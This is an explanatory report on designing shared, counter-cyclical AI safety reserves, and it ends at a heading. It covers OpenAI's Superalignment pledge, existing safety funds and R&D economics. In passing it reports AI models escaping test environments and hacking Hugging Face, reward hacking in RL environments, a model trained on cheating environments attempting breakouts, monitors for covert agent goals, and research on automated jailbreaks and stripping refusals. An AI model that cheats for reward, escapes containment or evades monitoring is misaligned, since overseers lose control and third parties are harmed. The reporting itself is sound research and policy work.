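# Shared AI safety compute and research reserves that adjust to commercial conditions

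## What is a shared safety reserve, and what would make it counter-cyclical?

A shared safety reserve is money or computing capacity that several AI developers pool and set aside for safety research, meaning work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already fund safety research in-house, from budgets they can cut or raise. Members of a reserve would instead agree in advance how much each contributes, what makes the contributions rise, and when the money or computing time goes to researchers.

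A counter-cyclical reserve builds up in a boom, when AI revenue, investment and competition rise fast. Spending on safety research can then hold steady or rise in a slump, when revenue or investment falls. No AI fund known to be operating works this way. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which pools more than $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists, but its published description contains no rule tying payments to commercial conditions.

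### Why developers might pool, and why they might not

The argument for pooling starts from the idea that safety findings are close to a public good, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define as something available to all that one party can use without leaving less for others. Once one laboratory publishes findings about how to see inside a model or make it more robust, its rivals can use them too. The laboratory that paid for the research bears the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit, so it spends less than the developers as a group would want and has some reason to wait for others to go first. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with the free-riding that holds back spending on climate and public health. The policy group ARI suggests that spending may also be low because developers believe safety research gets in the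 way of bringing products to market.

Safety research needs chips, money and specialist staff, all of which are scarce. A chip running one experiment, for example, cannot run another at the same time. A reserve pools these resources to produce research that everyone can use, including developers that paid nothing.

One argument against pooling is that much safety work is hard to separate from building a particular model. Blomquist and colleagues list some tasks that separate fairly cleanly, including monitoring tools, test protocols and incident response procedures. They find it harder to separate alignment research (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and some methods of "scalable oversight", which aim to let people supervise systems on tasks too hard to check directly. This work often needs an advanced model and may also make models more capable. An outside researcher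 with a grant may not have the unreleased model, its training records or the engineers who built it, all of which are available to a developer's own staff.

The same report contains a second objection. If companies have to share their advances while bearing the development costs, they may invest less themselves, and making safety everyone's duty can make the few companies that build the most powerful systems less accountable. Both objections apply most strongly to a reserve that would replace in-house safety teams. They apply less to one that supplements those teams and pays mainly for tools and tests that any developer could use, though members might still quietly cut their own budgets.

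### The parts of a reserve

Suppose four developers, called contributors or members, set up a shared safety reserve. They first need a contribution base, the quantity used to calculate each member's payment, and a contribution rate, the percentage of that base each member pays. For example, each might pay 2% of its yearly spending on compute, which is the use of AI chips, measured in chip-hours or in money at a stated price.

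The choice of base, such as compute spending or revenue, can greatly affect how fast contributions grow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. A contribution of 2% of that spending would have grown almost fourfold, from about $47 million to $179 million. The company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion over the same period, so 2% of revenue would have grown fourteenfold, from about $23 million to $326 million.

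Compute spending also follows business conditions with a delay. Anthropic links its recent revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Bills for chips ordered in a boom can arrive in a slump, so a levy on compute spending might keep rising for a while after revenue starts to fall.

Members could in principle base payments on something closer to the reserve's purpose, such as how little safety research each one does itself, but companies barely keep accounts of that, whereas total compute spending appears in their books. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels for a single week, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Anthropic plans its compute as one total and does not assess it workload by workload.

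Money is simple to store, but compute is not, because an unused chip-hour is lost. A reserve of compute would therefore have to own chips or hold contracts for future chip-hours. According to Gan, a developer that contributes chip-hours must either serve its customers less or do less research on making models more capable. In his model of one laboratory under a regulator, the better source depends on whether customers can use the capability-research chips once that research is finished. If they can, delaying the research is a large loss, and the chip-hours should come from those serving customers. If they cannot, capability research should contribute as well.

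The remaining parts govern movement in and out:

- The signal is a published measure that changes the contribution rate or permits a release. Members might agree, for instance, that the rate goes from 2% to 3% in any year when their combined revenue grows by more than half.
- The release rule is the formula or procedure that decides how much the reserve pays out, and when.
- The recipients are the people who get the grants or the chip-hours. They could be university groups, independent testing organisations or the members' own safety teams. Paying the members' own teams would answer part of the in-house objection, at the price of making it harder to tell whether the money added anything.

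### Budgets, reserves and rules

A yearly safety budget is a flow: so many dollars, or chip-hours, per year. A reserve is a stock, the amount that exists on a given date. A single line of arithmetic connects them:

reserve at the end of the year = reserve at the start + (contribution rate × contribution base) − payout

A promise to spend 2% of compute on safety every year does not by itself create a reserve. If the fund pays out everything it receives each year, its balance stays at zero, and safety research shrinks whenever total compute does. A reserve builds up only if, in some years, members pay in more than the fund pays out, which means leaving money unspent while researchers are asking for it.

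A reserve also needs a way to decide when to save and when to spend. Under a rule, members agree in advance how published figures will determine payments. Under case-by-case discretion, a board reviews the situation each year and decides. The AI Safety Fund uses discretion. Its managers say that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. Discretion copes better with unforeseen events, but the members who fund the board can pressure it when paying is hardest for them. A fund can also combine the two by setting contributions by formula and letting experts choose the projects.

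Gan estimates how much is lost by committing to a fixed rule in advance. In his model, a regulator sets the shares of compute for safety, capability research and customers before learning how well safety research works. He tests this across 13 hypothetical versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, the fixed rule left the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of the best choice made with full knowledge. Where safety work did advance capability, the gap was larger, up to 5.9 points in his main case. The comparison covers only uncertainty about the science. The laboratory's compute grows smoothly throughout, with no slump and no rival that reacts, so we can infer little from the result about how a rule would perform when revenue collapses.

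### One fund through a boom and a slump

A firm rule can still make matters worse in a slump. If a fund receives 2% of its members' compute spending, and that spending doubles and then halves, the fund's income does the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 (boom) | Year 3 (slump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' compute spending | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Paid in at 2% | $200 million | $400 million | $200 million |
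| Payout if the fund spends all it receives | $200 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| Payout if the fund keeps to one level | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Payout if the fund saves for the slump and then spends all | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |

The fund that spends all it receives is pro-cyclical because its payouts rise in the boom and fall in the slump. Research groups would therefore hire in the second year and dismiss people in the third. If the members held back $200 million in the boom, they could afford either the same payout every year or one that doubles in the slump. The reserve is counter-cyclical in both cases because it builds up while business is good.

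Members could keep payouts steady without a reserve by promising a flat $200 million a year. But they would have to make the third year's payment from that year's income, during the slump, when each member has the best excuse to ask to be let off. With a reserve, members have already paid in the money for the slump before it begins.

A signal that adjusts the contribution rate can strengthen the effect. If the rate rises to 3% in the boom and falls to 1% in the slump, members pay in $600 million in the second year and $100 million in the third. If the fund pays out $200 million in each of the first two years, it enters the third with $400 million. The new contributions give it $500 million to spend, even though members are paying half of what they paid in the first year.

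Saving in a boom shrinks shared safety research relative to members' compute spending. In the table's boom year, the steady payout equals 1% of that spending, down from 2% the year before, and this may well be the year when capabilities advance fastest. Gan finds that safety work should come early relative to the compute that serves customers, since knowledge gained early lowers all the later risk. His result depends on the danger passing once a period of rapid progress is over, and it concerns a single laboratory's use of chips. Still, it is a real argument against holding back too much in a boom, and anyone proposing a counter-cyclical fund needs to answer it.

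### Two meanings of "commercial conditions"

Commercial conditions cover at least two things: how much money developers have, and how hard they compete for customers, chips and staff and to release the stronger model first. The example so far has combined these into a single number that goes up in good times and down in bad times.

In a boom, money tends to be plentiful, but companies compete for chips and the time of skilled staff, so a safety team with a full budget may still have to wait for machines. In the filing that Tom's Hardware analysed, Anthropic says it has consistently had more customer demand than compute. In a slump, money is scarce, but chips may be cheap because companies that rented or bought too many want to get rid of them.

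Events in late 2026 fit this picture only in part, because money was running short for some potential members of a reserve but not for others. In November, Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* described newly listed Anthropic trading well below its offer price of $83, and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielding almost 18%. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, lenders and money managers said raising cash for data centres had become much harder within months. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reported that the largest cloud companies had by then sold $296 billion of bonds that year, more than Goldman Sachs had forecast for the full year. Anthropic also had more cash at the end of June than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire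 Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

There was little sign that competition had eased. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing as a refusal to slow down alone and a claim that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. The filing shows that a company with an enormous amount of cash may still feel it has nothing to spare. But it came before the November slide in share prices, so it cannot show how the company would behave in a long slump.

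Chip rents also did not reliably follow AI share prices, so a reserve may find cheap chips in a slump but cannot count on them. In the autumn of 2026, AI-linked shares were selling off while the rent for Nvidia's H200 chip stood 160% above its January level, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The Russian technology site iXBT used the same data provider but put the rise at 143% in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), adding that rents for two other Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200, had dropped about 23% below the January level in the first quarter before recovering. Later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* pointed to a sudden oversupply. But in the week to 28 November, the B200's rent rose 4.7% while that of the newer B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental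 Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

These prices determine how much computing time a payout buys. At $9.52 an hour, the B200 price that EconoTimes gives, $200 million buys about 21 million chip-hours. If a boom doubled both the payout and the price, $400 million would buy the same 21 million, so a fund that was pro-cyclical in dollars would be steady in computing time. If the price halved in a slump, $200 million would buy about 42 million chip-hours.

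A reserve of money therefore helps with one of the two conditions, the shortage of funds. It helps much less when developers have plenty of cash but the chips and people are already tied up in competitive work.

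## What happens to safety resources when commercial pressure rises or money runs short?

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which existed from July 2023 to May 2024, ran short of compute while the company was launching products. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of a large quantity of compute to the problem the team worked on. People who knew the team's work later told a reporter that it never received anything close to that.

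### The 20% pledge

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as able as a human one, which would need vast amounts of compute to run. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

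People read that sentence in several ways. Taken literally, "secured to date" limits the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, so later purchases would not increase it. The South China Morning Post wrote of compute the company "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* simply described a team with 20% of OpenAI's compute.

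The schedule was also unclear. One person familiar with the team told Fortune editor Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, also reports that the company had no clear way of calculating the amount.

To see how much these differences matter, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the pledge and then doubled its capacity every year.

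| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 20% of whatever it has that year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% of the July 2023 amount for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

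Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, safety gets fifteen times as much compute as under the least generous ones. If the base stays at the July 2023 amount, a company that contributes the full 20% of that amount every year gives safety 2.5% of its compute in the fourth year. OpenAI could have kept its pledge while safety research shrank as a share of a fast-growing company. Tying the contribution base to current revenue or compute spending avoids this.

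It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so OpenAI could in principle count alignment work done elsewhere in the company.

### What the team received

Kahn's account rests on about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, who said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They told him that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and that the team's allocation was set in the same way and was far less than 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, called "flex" compute, for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

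In May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then disbanded their team of about 25 and moved its remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on controlling future ones. Kahn quotes nothing about the 20% from their reply.

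The evidence for a shortage is fairly strong, because Leike described it under his own name. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker. Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got near 20%, but he has no measured share, and if the pledge left most of the compute to the fourth year, OpenAI still had three years to deliver when it closed the team. The refused flex requests are stronger evidence because, however the pledge is read, the team asked for chips and the company preferred to use them for something else.

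It is harder to say how much commercial pressure contributed. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. The case is equally consistent with safety research losing the competition for chips in a boom and with the team losing its advocate, and a quarterly budget left the team exposed to both.

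OpenAI was also losing people. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that nearly half the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the several months up to August 2024. If his estimate is roughly right, restoring the compute in the autumn would have solved only part of the problem, because many of the people who knew how to use it had left.

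### Moves towards safety in the boom of 2026

Commercial booms don't always take resources away from safety work: during the 2026 boom, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved substantial resources towards safety and security.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company began moving staff to security and safeguards work in early April. Its revenue was rising fast at the time, but its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using far more autonomous AI agents inside the company. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left their work on training models to help with safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had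 to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

These moves came before the incidents that made AI security front-page news in July. Anthropic was responding to a danger it expected, when its engineers could have been building commercial products instead.

In April Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success at set tasks. The environments are those tasks and their scoring. Anthropic had been producing them faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn its reward by cheating. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them.

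At OpenAI, the change came after models it was testing for offensive hacking skills escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, until 28 August, and that some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after that run restarted.

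OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models at work. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for monitored inference (running a model to produce outputs). The figure is a share of that inference compute, not of the company's total, and is unrelated to the 20% in the Superalignment pledge. If a developer used a quarter of its compute on inference that needed monitoring, the monitoring would add 5% to its total. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not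 bill customers for the cost. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says the company later extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost".

Investigating the break-in was cheap by comparison. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used for it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Work on customer-facing products continued, so the pause mainly delayed the company's own frontier research. When OpenAI began moving work into more secure computing environments, it moved safety and alignment work first. In 2023 and 2024, according to Kahn's sources, a safety team that asked for extra chips was usually turned down.

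### Why the two periods differ

All these accounts of 2026 come from the companies themselves, which had good reason to show that they were taking the incidents seriously. But pausing a training run or taking 150 engineers off product work is expensive, and it would be odd for a company to invent delays to its own products. It is harder to tell whether these moves helped the kind of research a shared reserve would fund.

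Most of the effort went into protecting each company's own models and machines. Anthropic's engineers cut the number of accounts with access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and OpenAI isolated its training systems from the internet. Companies have a strong private reason to do this, since they bear much of the damage if a model escapes or is stolen. OpenAI's release of Astra also depended on it. Superalignment, by contrast, offered a distant benefit that any rival could share. One would expect this difference from the public-good argument for pooling.

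The 2026 effort did produce some public research. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which earlier models had cheated or its reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, behaved much better. Anthropic takes this as evidence that cheating during training can make a model willing to cause harm in pursuit of a task. The experiment required the company's own flawed environments and an advanced model to train on them, so a reserve could not easily have paid outsiders to do it.

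Anthropic also intended the engineers' reassignment to be temporary. It set conditions for their return, and most had gone back within months. OpenAI's monitoring looks more lasting because its cost grows with use. But a four-year research programme cannot rely on the attention that follows an accident. These cases also don't show how either company would have responded to the same danger while short of cash.

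### Counting publications

No developer publishes a regular record of its safety spending, though one would be better evidence than any of these episodes. Anthropic has estimated safety's share of its research compute, but only for one week.

The closest thing to a long data series counts publications instead. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time.

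The safety share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. If each company's publications reflected its spending, the commercial boom alone would not easily explain these differences, since all three companies went through it.

But they probably don't reflect it very well. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, which makes its share look too low. Another noted that developers keep most of their work on improving their main models secret, while DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science. Finke warns that a blog post at one company and a paper at another are not the same unit, and that the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly do. He also suggests that Anthropic's safety work may have held steady while its product teams published more.

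The method also counts a two-page post and a year-long project as one item each. An AI developer could double its safety budget without changing the count, or raise the count by splitting one project into three posts. The study is very weak evidence, in either direction, of how safety spending responds to a boom, and it would be a poor basis for setting anyone's contributions to a reserve.

### When the money disappears

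The companies discussed so far had growing incomes. The main example of a sudden loss of money in AI safety comes from philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund, which gave grants for AI safety and other causes, depended on wealth that Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made from their cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In November 2022, FTX went bankrupt within days of a rush of withdrawals. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised. FTX's new managers later tried to recover some of the money paid to grant recipients.

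That funding shock happened without a slump in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom, in the same month. A reserve that paid out only when AI revenue fell would not have helped the many safety researchers who had just lost their funding. The fund's grants were also only as safe as the fortune behind them, and any developer's pledge to pay from future revenue has the same weakness.

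One collapse caused by a failed exchange is weak evidence of how safety budgets behave in an ordinary downturn. Economists have much more data on research and development (R&D) in general, though none of the studies below separates out safety research.

### What economists find about research over the cycle

*On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (Barlevy, 2007) starts from the fact that companies tend to do less research in bad times. In theory they should do more, because moving a worker from the production line to the laboratory loses fewer sales when demand is weak.

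Barlevy's explanation is that inventors have reason to focus on short-term profits. A discovery also gives rivals something to improve on, and the more time passes, the more likely it is that one of them has overtaken the inventor. She can therefore count only on the early profits. These are largest in a boom, so companies do their research then, even though workers are most valuable elsewhere at that time and society would do better to wait. Barlevy allows that other forces may make some pro-cyclical research desirable, but he expects research to rise and fall too much with the economy.

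Barlevy's earlier working paper, *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2004), contains the mathematics behind this. Labour goes either to production or to research, and the productivity of production switches between a high and a low level. If R workers do research on a product, the chance of a breakthrough at any moment is φR, where φ is the productivity of research. Since φ stays the same through the cycle while production workers become less productive in a slump, a planner who cared about everyone would put at least as many people into research in the slump as in the boom. Private companies are more inclined to do research in booms, but in the simplest version of the model this inclination is too weak to reverse the pattern, because profits swing no more than the rest of the economy. Once Barlevy makes profits swing as sharply as they do in reality,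 research rises in booms and falls in slumps.

He estimates that the bad timing costs society three times as much as business cycles do in the economist Robert Lucas's well-known 1987 estimate. Lucas's figure was very small, so three times that is still modest. His own estimate also comes from the model and cannot be carried over to AI safety, where a delayed discovery might matter for reasons unrelated to economic growth.

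In the working paper, Barlevy compared growth in American industry's R&D with growth in the economy and found that they moved together, though less closely after 1980. He then looked at listed companies that should have had no trouble paying for research in a recession, such as those with at least $50 million in cash, about the top fifth of his sample. Their R&D followed the economy even more closely than that of listed companies as a whole, and its average growth fell in every recession, so a shortage of cash could not fully explain the pattern.

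*Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004 and reached a different result for companies that could borrow freely. They invested more in R&D in bad times, consistent with the theory. The pattern reversed as credit got tighter, but only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets that a lender could seize.

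The two findings conflict on what rich companies do. Barlevy sorted companies by fixed amounts of cash or net worth, which selects big companies as much as financially unconstrained ones, and he studied a different country over a longer period. Neither result clearly overrides the other. Other American evidence tends to support Barlevy on the overall pattern. *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, a 2007 working paper covering 20 manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1998, also found R&D to be pro-cyclical. Its results are consistent with both cash shortages and improvements in technology as causes.

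Aghion and colleagues also found that in the companies with the tightest credit, R&D plunged in recessions and did not rise in proportion when business recovered. If safety research behaves the same way, a steady ten-year average could hide permanent losses, because a good year would not make up for the bad one before it. That is a strong argument for a reserve to pay out during a slump instead of trying to rebuild research afterwards.

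### From research in general to safety research

Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), cited by Sedgley, Burger and Tan, found that R&D rises and falls more closely with the business cycle in industries where products go out of date faster and patents protect them less. AI looks like such an industry, because models go out of date within months and rivals learn quickly from one another.

But Barlevy's explanation depends on researchers chasing profits, and a published safety finding may bring its author little profit in a boom or a slump. A boom therefore gives a developer more reason to expand capability research but little more reason to expand safety research. Because both use the same chips, safety's share of compute will probably fall in a boom, even if the amount rises, unless a danger to the company itself brings resources back to safety, as happened in 2026.

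If customers want less computing time in a slump, a company gives up less revenue by assigning chips to a safety team. That helps a team inside a developer with plenty of cash, and the French evidence suggests such a developer might even do more research. A company that depends on lenders is more likely to cut research, and a university group or independent testing organisation that relies on grants has no other source of money if its funders stop paying.

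A fund that only saved money for slumps would have been of little use to the Superalignment team, which needed chips in 2023 and 2024 and had to ask its own managers for them. It might have greatly helped the researchers whose grants vanished with FTX, if it could have paid them when the AI industry was not in a slump.

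## What shared pools for AI safety exist, and how are they sized and released?

At least four pools offer or promise outside researchers money or computing time for AI safety. None has a published rule for refilling it, signal for adjusting contributions, or plan to save in good years for bad ones. The table compares them with a much larger pool of computing credits for general science, which eleven companies promised to the Genesis Mission, an American government programme, in October 2026.

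| | Contributors | Amount | Form | Duration | Who decides on awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic funders | More than $10 million | Cash | Since October 2023, no end date | Frontier Model Forum manages it; until 2025 the Meridian Institute did |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropic funders | £27 million (about $36 million) | Cash and cloud credits | Since July 2025, in rounds | UK AI Security Institute runs it, with expert advisers |
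| Center for AI Safety cluster | Center for AI Safety | 256 chips | Chips | No stated end | The Center's staff |
| Nvidia's UK pledge | Nvidia | $250 million | Computing time | Five years, $50 million a year | Not announced |
| Genesis Mission credits (not a safety pool) | Eleven technology companies | $2.4 billion | Credits and software tools | Not stated, except for one company | Not stated, except for one company |

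### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund's money comes from the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum names these contributors but doesn't say how much each paid or how they settled on the total. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a contribution rate or tell whether the richer companies paid more.

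The fund made its first grants in April 2024. At that time the Meridian Institute ran it as an independent administrator, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Late that year the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of AI agents and synthetic content. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum, which is the contributors' own association, began managing the fund directly.

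Researchers who answered the call waited about a year for the results. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. They shared over $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each. The change of administrator probably explains some of the delay, but a reserve meant to rescue research groups in a slump would have to pay much faster, because few groups can keep their staff for a year without money.

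Most of the winning projects build tests or monitoring tools. Apollo Research, for example, is working on monitors that would catch an AI agent secretly pursuing its own aims, without needing access to the model's internals. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. Blomquist and colleagues counted such work among the easiest to hand to outsiders.

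The fund's remaining balance is hard to determine but probably small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) puts the amount allocated through the fund at more than $10 million, and the Forum describes the size of the whole fund the same way. The Forum still has "remaining funds" to spend, which is possible because neither total is exact. It has not said that anyone will top up the fund. The contribution rate after the first payments is zero, so each grant brings the fund closer to running out.

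### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that assesses advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million per project, £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital for start-ups working on alignment. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's notice to applicants, gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant.

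This pool has a broader group of backers than the AI Safety Fund, including public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, companies, and charitable funders. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Anthropic and AWS both provide computing resources, and the advisory board includes two Turing Award winners and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

The UK AI Security Institute later announced another £12 million for the Alignment Project, bringing the total to £27 million, along with the project's first 60 awards. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

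A pool without a formula can still grow in a boom, but this one grew because organisers persuaded new contributors to join. Anthropic and AWS had no obligation to contribute more as their businesses expanded. The British government confirmed the additions at the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting where companies get some public credit for giving. Officials could ask again during a slump, but the companies could refuse.

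The UK AI Security Institute's pages are inconsistent about whether any of this money remains. Its announcement gives £27 million as the total support for alignment research, but elsewhere the institute puts the amount awarded in the first round at over £27 million, spread across more than 60 projects. If the second figure is right, the first round used all the money, at an average of about £450,000 per project, and another round would need new funding. Neither page mentions money held back for later.

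### A cluster of chips

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lends chips free of charge to researchers working on the safety of machine learning, instead of giving grants. Its cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 chips, a model that went on sale in 2020. The center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines with eight chips each, running in Oracle's cloud. If the chips ran without a break, they would supply about 2.2 million chip-hours a year.

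The Center has the most detailed release procedure of the four safety pools. Its staff first approve each project, and then a scheduling program called SLURM queues the jobs, giving lower priority to those that need many chips. A researcher whose job is stuck can ask the staff to move it up. Anyone who uses the chips for an unapproved purpose can lose access.

This procedure responds to demand from researchers, not to conditions in the AI industry. The Center for AI Safety warns users that demand rises before major conference deadlines, when they may be unable to reserve chips and the scheduler alone may set priorities. The Center can't save unused chip-hours from a quiet month, but a fund with cash could rent extra chips before deadlines, if any were available.

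By 2025 the Center was accepting new outside applications only from researchers who had grants from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety research. That saves the Center much of the work of judging applicants, but if Schmidt Sciences made fewer grants, fewer new researchers would qualify for the cluster.

A small pool of this kind can support influential work. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* lists one project that developed an automated method for getting past the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems. Another project used a few hundred dollars of further training to cut the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 model refused harmful requests to below 1%. Both produced important findings about weaknesses in models, with far less compute than it takes to train a leading model.

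### Nvidia's promise to Britain

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* connects the pledge to Britain's wish to lead in assessing AI risks, although no major AI developer is based there. The pledge works out to $50 million a year, which is more than the total size of either the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project.

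Nvidia stated its schedule clearly, unlike OpenAI in its Superalignment pledge. The company will pay for time on chips owned by British cloud companies, only for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London will get some of the time, and the wider research community will get most of it. Nvidia has not announced who will choose among those other researchers, and it has not yet agreed on the cloud providers or the commercial terms.

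Those terms will determine how much computing time the pledge provides over the business cycle. If Nvidia spent a fixed $50 million a year at market prices, for example, it could buy about 5.3 million chip-hours at EconoTimes' B200 price of $9.52 an hour, enough to keep 600 chips running all year. If a slump halved the price, the same money would keep 1,200 running, so researchers would get more computing time even though no one had designed the pledge to do that. If Nvidia instead signed a five-year contract for a set number of chips, researchers would get the same amount of computing time throughout.

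Nvidia has not said that it will set aside the $250 million now. It appears to be promising five yearly payments from its income, and it would probably suffer badly if developers stopped buying chips. Its press release includes a legal warning, like those companies attach to almost any forecast, that the value, timing and delivery of the compute may differ from what Nvidia expects.

The research area is also broad. The Oxford group develops ways for AI systems to learn and adapt, and the University College London group explores new designs for open-source AI. Such projects could make AI safer, more capable, or both, and some of the work will use Nvidia's own security software. This creates some risk of relabelling, or counting work that mainly improves a product or a model's capabilities as safety research. The risk is hard to judge until the award criteria are published.

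### The Genesis Mission credits

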